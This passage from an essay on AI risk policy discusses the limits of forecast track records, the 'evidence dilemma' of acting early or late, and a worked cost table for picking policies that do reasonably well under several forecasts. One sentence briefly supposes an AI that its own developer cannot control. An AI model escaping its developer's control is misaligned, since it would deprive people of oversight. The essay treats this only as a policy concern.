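A good track record does not show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster might put the chance of a disaster at 1% when the other puts it at one in a million, yet their Brier scores would be almost the same. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, their forecasts differ on only 1% of questions, and by at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.0001 to the score on each of those questions. Averaged over all questions, the difference is less than one in a million. Luck has a much larger effect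 on the scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know what to do with such risk estimates. Lina Khan, then the head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

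They are right that no one should base a law on the difference between 1% and 3%. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably make the danger worse, and a reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. An official who ignores all the estimates still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small. Their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts has held up less well, since the experts did better on the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks.

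### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready. O'Shaughnessy would wait for evidence that superintelligence is more than science fiction, but by then there might be little time to prepare.

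Governments can make the dilemma less painful by choosing policies that do reasonably well whichever forecast is right. Suppose that very powerful AI will arrive either within two years or not for fifteen, and that three policies have these costs, in invented units:

| Policy | Cost if AI arrives soon | Cost if it arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| License all large models now | 20 | 40 |
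| Build testing capacity and prepare emergency powers | 35 | 5 |

If the chance of early arrival is p, waiting costs 100p on average, licensing costs 40 − 20p, and building capacity costs 5 + 30p. Waiting is cheapest if p is below about 7%, licensing is cheapest if p is above 70%, and building capacity is cheapest in between. Two officials who put the chance at 15% and 60% can therefore agree to build capacity. Forecasts still matter near the boundaries, and the boundaries depend on the size of the worst loss. If early arrival cost an unprepared country 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be cheapest only if p were below about 0.5%.

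Narayanan and Kapoor also call for policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The same reader wanted to add that the policies should help if the risk is high, which is a harder test. Security testing for hospitals and power grids easily meets the first test, since hackers already exist, but it would do little about an AI that its own developer could not control.

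Leicht's main proposal in 2024 was to give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field for themselves. This would help prevent several of the mistakes described above. A government with its own measurements would not have had to judge the trend by GPT-5's reception, or Mythos by what Anthropic had to gain. But a government has to hire testers before it knows whether it will need them. The June 2026 order gives American officials up to 30 days with a new model, which is too little time to recruit testers.
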